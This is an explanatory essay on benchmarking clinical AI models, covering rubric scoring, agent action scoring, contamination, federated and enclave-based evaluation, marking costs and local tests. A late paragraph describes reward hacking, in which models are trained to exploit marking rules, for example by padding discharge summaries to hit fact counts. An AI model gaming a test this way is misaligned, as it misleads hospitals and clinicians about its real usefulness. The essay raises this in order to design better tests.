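*Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how often cancer specialists differ. In an American study, reviewers assessed the same cases twice, and their recommendations conflicted in 21% of them. In Japan, 12 hospital boards that choose treatments based on tumour genetics each assessed the same 50 simulated patients, and on average they matched a central panel's recommendations 62% of the time. A model that scored 62% would be doing as well as a typical board, even though that would look like a failing score on a leaderboard.

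Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese AI company Baichuan, would keep a single correct answer for settled questions, such as the stage of a cancer. For open decisions, they propose marking each response from 0 to 2 on six criteria: whether the model notices missing information, uses evidence properly, compares the alternatives, weighs risks and uncertainty, considers the patient's wishes, and respects safety limits. A response containing an unsafe recommendation or invented evidence would fail, whatever its total mark. At least two clinicians would practise on shared examples and then mark independently.

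Under this scheme, a model that explained its choice well could get full marks either for switching the man from ticagrelor to another drug or for waiting a few days to see whether his breathlessness passed. Stopping ticagrelor without replacing it would fail, because a clot could block his new stent. The scheme is only a proposal, and it grades the model's explanation, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking the sources and changing details of the case to see whether the advice changes as it should.

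Giving credit for other reasonable readings of a question may matter more for choosing among good models than for ruling out bad ones. When Cahoon and colleagues gave this credit, the best and worst systems kept their places, but one version of Kimi K2.6 rose from tenth to fourth.

The order of an agent's actions matters as well as its final answer. An agent that diagnoses the man's heart attack after ordering two scans and waiting for the results has named the right disease, but he needed an electrocardiogram in the first few minutes. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (*PLOS Medicine*, July 2026), Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues propose scoring every action in the sequence on whether it made sense at the time, whether it was safe, and whether it wasted money or tests. Because several sequences may be acceptable, they suggest that panels of specialists define a range of good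 practice and update it as the evidence changes.

Marking the steps an agent takes is a better test, but it could easily become too rigid. Zhou and colleagues warn that marking set steps can replace one form of answer-matching with another. A panel can avoid some of this by requiring only the steps that every safe path must contain, such as checking for drug allergies before prescribing. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that realistic simulations and continuing expert help will be expensive.

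### Unseen cases and new versions

Testing models on public questions leads to arguments that nobody can settle. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that after the *Nature Medicine* comparison ranked general-purpose models above OpenEvidence, the company objected that the benchmarks were contaminated. OpenEvidence had an obvious interest in saying so, but fresh cases would have removed the objection. *Beyond the Leaderboard* checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found widespread failure to address the risk of contamination.

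*MedBench v4* (2025) describes a Chinese testing service that keeps the correct answers on its own server and changes its questions. A company can let the service send random questions to its model, or download a random set and upload the model's replies. The service also fixes the version of each model and limits how often anyone can submit. Companies still receive the questions and could save them and work out the answers, so the service needs a steady supply of new questions.

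Cahoon and colleagues have shown that a model can write new questions from recent records, though a sample of each batch still needs checking. But new cases make scores harder to compare. If this year's model scores three points lower than last year's, it may be worse or the cases may be harder. Testers can find out which by running last year's model on the new cases, if the company still offers it. They could also reuse 100 of the 300 cases from year to year, without ever releasing them.

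Retesting matters because an upgrade can introduce new errors even when it raises overall accuracy. Suppose an old version gets 240 of 300 cases right and its replacement gets 246. The new version may have fixed 24 errors and introduced 18. If several of the 18 involve dangerous drugs, a hospital may prefer to delay the upgrade. It can identify the new errors only by running both versions on the same cases. A change to the model's instructions or the hospital's note templates is also a good reason to retest.

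### Sending the model to the records

In federated evaluation, each hospital runs the test on its own computers and returns only the scores. The main platform for this in medicine is MedPerf, from MLCommons, a non-profit group of companies and universities. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which 32 hospitals on six continents used MedPerf to test 41 models.

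A MedPerf test of discharge summaries would work like this:

1. A committee, which might include clinicians, patients' representatives and a regulator, defines the task, the kinds of patient to include and the marking rule. It packages the software for preparing notes and scoring answers, together with an example model.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation software on its own notes, adds the reference answers and checks the result. It tells the platform that the dataset exists but doesn't upload it.
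3. Developers package their models in the same format and run the benchmark locally to check that each model works with it. The committee then decides whether to approve the models that pass this check.
4. Each hospital downloads the approved models, decides whether they are safe to run, and has them write summaries of its patients' stays. The scoring software compares these with the reference answers. The computer doesn't need an internet connection while this happens.
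5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to send them. The platform combines the scores from all the hospitals that agree.

The scores reveal far less about patients than the notes do, so hospitals may be more willing to take part. MedPerf also offers standard legal terms, because separate data agreements can take months to negotiate.

The tumour competition is good evidence that hospitals can organize such a test, but a test of discharge summaries would be harder to run. A computer can measure how closely two outlines of a tumour match, but marking a summary takes judgement. Each hospital would need its own clinicians to do the marking, or a model judge that ran on its own computers. Markers in Lyon and Boston could first practise on summaries for the same invented patients, so that they applied the rubric in the same way.

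Hospitals also store information differently. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents another platform, finds that MedPerf only partly solves this problem. Each benchmark has its own software for converting data, with no complete system for matching one hospital's terms to another's. A conversion error might drop the drug list from every note at one hospital, and testers would wrongly attribute the resulting mistakes to the model.

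The main drawback is that outsiders never see the cases. They might learn that a model scored 63% in one hospital but be unable to find out why. The hospital's staff could help by publishing a few typical errors, rewritten as cases about invented patients.

### Protecting a company's model too

Step 4 works for open-weight models, but a company that sells access to its model usually won't let dozens of hospitals download the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues listed model protection as unfinished. They also planned for MedPerf to test these companies' models through a small program that sends notes to the company's servers, which would mean the notes leave the hospital.

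A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes it as a sealed area of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read. Data stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. The hardware can also produce a proof, called an attestation, that it is genuine and is running a particular program.

In August 2026, according to Mitchell, MLCommons and Google launched a version of MedPerf that runs in enclaves on Google's cloud. A test of a commercial model in such a system would typically go as follows:

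1. The hospital and the company agree on the exact program that will run, including the scoring software and what it may output.
2. The company encrypts its weights and the hospital encrypts its notes. Each keeps its own key.
3. The cloud provider starts the program in an enclave.
4. The hardware sends an attestation to both sides. Each side releases its key to the enclave only if the attestation matches the program they agreed on.
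5. The enclave decrypts the weights and notes, the model writes its summaries, and a model judge scores them.
6. The scores leave the enclave, which then erases everything else.

If someone secretly changed the program to copy the notes elsewhere, the attestation would no longer match and the hospital's key would not be released. But if the agreed program already had that flaw, the enclave would run it anyway, so both sides need someone who can read the code.

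Google has let outsiders test a commercial model in roughly this way. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that its partners had begun putting confidential questions to a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed environment. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. These weren't medical tests, and Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so Google had less to lose from a leak. The pilot suggests a medical version is practical, but hospitals would still have to persuade companies to offer their best models.

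Enclaves would help with retesting too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose attestation rules specify the approved versions of the model and its instructions. With such rules, a tester could be sure that the company hadn't changed the model between two runs.

Patients would have to trust the chip makers and the cloud company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses their joint role as a limit of the method. Purely mathematical methods, which compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, would require less trust, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) notes that they require a lot of computation for models that generate text.

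Hospitals that only want to test open-weight models don't need to protect the weights, but they may lack computers large enough to run them. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) reports that CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, provides separate environments for research on patient records, set up so that the centre can't see the data.

### What the marking would cost

Clinicians' time would probably be the largest cost. As an illustration, suppose two clinicians marked a model's answers to 300 cases for each of MedHELM's 121 tasks, and each rating took ten minutes:

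121 × 300 × 2 × 10 minutes = 726,000 minutes = 12,100 hours

Marking one model's answers would take about seven people working full-time for a year, and marking ten models' answers would take 121,000 hours. These estimates are optimistic for tasks that use long records, because ten minutes per answer is enough only if somebody has already picked out the important facts.

Computing would cost much less than clinicians' time. Cahoon and colleagues' figures imply that running Claude Opus 4.7 on their 508 questions, with as many recent notes as it could read, cost about $970, or $1.90 a question. At that rate, all 36,300 cases would cost about $70,000, whereas 12,100 hours of clinicians' time at $100 an hour would cost $1.2 million.

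Several changes would reduce the marking:

| Plan | Hours for one model | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 12,100 | – |
| 100 cases per task instead of 300 | 4,033 | Precision, and the chance to find rarer errors |
| A second clinician for only one answer in five | 7,260 | Most of the evidence on where clinicians disagree |
| A model judge for every answer, with two clinicians checking 30 per task | 1,210 | Errors that the judge misses outside the checked sample |
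| A rubric for each case, which cuts each rating to three minutes | 3,630, after 18,150 to write the rubrics | Errors that nobody thought to put in the rubric |

Cutting a test from 300 cases to 100 makes it harder to rule out dangerous errors, which matters a great deal for prescriptions. A model that makes no such errors in 300 cases could still make them in up to 1% of cases, and with 100 cases that limit rises to 3%. The cut seems harmless if the aim is to estimate average accuracy, where the margin of error for a model with 80% accuracy rises from about 4.5 points to 8.

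A model judge saves the most time, and testers can use the clinicians' sample to correct its average:

corrected score = judge's score on all cases + (clinicians' score − judge's score on the checked cases)

Suppose the judge passes 84% of 300 discharge summaries. Clinicians also mark 30 of them. The judge passes 27 of the 30 (90%), while the clinicians fail three of those 27 and pass 24 in total (80%). The model's score is therefore corrected down by 10 points, from 84% to 74%. The margin of error is about 11 or 12 points, compared with about 14 if the testers had used only the 30 summaries marked by clinicians. A judge that makes this many mistakes adds little. It would help more if it agreed with the clinicians more often, or if they checked more cases.

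Rubrics save time when several models are tested on the same cases. The figures in the table assume that two clinicians each spend 15 minutes per case writing the rubric. With that extra work, testing one model takes longer than it would without rubrics, but testing three or more takes less time. For ten models, the total is 54,450 hours instead of 121,000. Adding new cases would reduce these savings, because replacing a quarter of the cases each year would require about 4,500 hours of rubric-writing.

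A reasonable compromise would be to have clinicians mark everything for the 30 most dangerous tasks (3,000 hours) and use a judge with 30 checked cases for each of the other 91 (910 hours). This is still a lot of work, at about a third of the hours in the full plan, but researchers have already organized large groups of physicians to produce HealthBench's rubrics and NOHARM's ratings.

### Checking scores against care

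Alaa and colleagues argue that benchmark developers should always state exactly what their scores are meant to show, and that hospitals should check the claim against their own data. For a benchmark of discharge summaries, for example, the developers might claim that a model with a higher score will leave fewer drug errors in patients' files.

A hospital could test whether a better benchmark score helps patients. It would first have the model draft summaries that nobody uses, and compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on the benchmark. It would then let doctors use the drafts and have pharmacists check a random sample of the signed summaries. Suppose 5% of the drafts contain a serious drug error but only 1% of the signed summaries do. If a new model halves the error rate in the drafts but the rate in the signed summaries stays at 1%, the better score hasn't helped patients,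 perhaps because doctors have become less careful in checking the drafts.

Checking 1,000 signed summaries would measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. This is far easier than running a trial large enough to detect a change in deaths, but it gives weaker evidence because some of the errors would never have hurt anyone. Testing two models at one hospital can't show that a benchmark predicts much. Dozens of hospitals would have to compare benchmark scores with error rates in the same way, and federated evaluation would let them do so without sharing patient files.

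### A shared suite or local tests

Researchers writing in Nature Medicine called for standardized tests based on clinical tasks before hospitals deploy highly capable systems, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). Karargyris and colleagues noted in 2023 that regulators in the United States, Europe and India were drafting rules for medical AI and agreed on the need to validate models on a large scale. *MedBench v4* offers its Chinese service as a common reference for hospitals and regulators. Agreeing that validation is necessary doesn't settle who should pay for it or whether every hospital should rely on the same set of tests.

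One objection is that a broad average can hide a dangerous failure. If a model scores 90% on 120 tasks and 20% on a prescription task, its average is still 89.4%. An average can also hide failures within a single task. Cahoon and colleagues found that models given the most recent notes recalled 16 points less, on average, when part of the answer lay very far back in the record. They conclude that a good overall score doesn't show that a model can search records reliably in general.

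Publishing a separate score for each task, with a pass mark for safety, would solve much of this problem. It would also produce some false alarms, because with 121 scores and the usual 95% confidence intervals, about six true values will fall outside their intervals by chance. When a score is surprisingly low, testers should therefore repeat the test on new cases, though a hospital would be wise to stop using the model for that task in the meantime.

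Another objection is that companies will train their models to pass any test that influences sales. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this reward hacking when the score improves but the model's usefulness doesn't. Unseen cases prevent memorization, but they don't stop a company from exploiting the marking rule. If a test only counts how many required facts a summary contains, the easiest way to raise the score is to write longer summaries. Cahoon and colleagues also measured how much of each reply was in the reference answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best recall, it was only 43%. Nearly all the extra material was true, but a doctor has to read it. A test that penalizes padding gives companies less reason to add it. And patients benefit if a company trains its model to notice changes of drug because the test rewards that.

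The strongest argument against a national suite is that a hospital needs to know how well a model will work on its own patients. A national average would have been of little use to the institution where the tumour model was 63% accurate. Under the earlier assumptions, a hospital could mark 300 of its own discharge summaries in 100 hours, a modest amount of work before buying software that its doctors will use every day.

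A local test of 300 cases is too small to reliably find an error that affects one patient in a thousand, and a hospital that writes its own test may repeat mistakes that others have already corrected. A small clinic may not have 100 hours to spare for testing. Hospitals would do better to share the task definitions, rubrics and checks on the judges. Each hospital with the resources could then run the test on its own notes and use its own score to decide what to buy. Pooling the results would reveal rarer errors and give small clinics some guidance, especially if they could see the scores of hospitals with similar patients.
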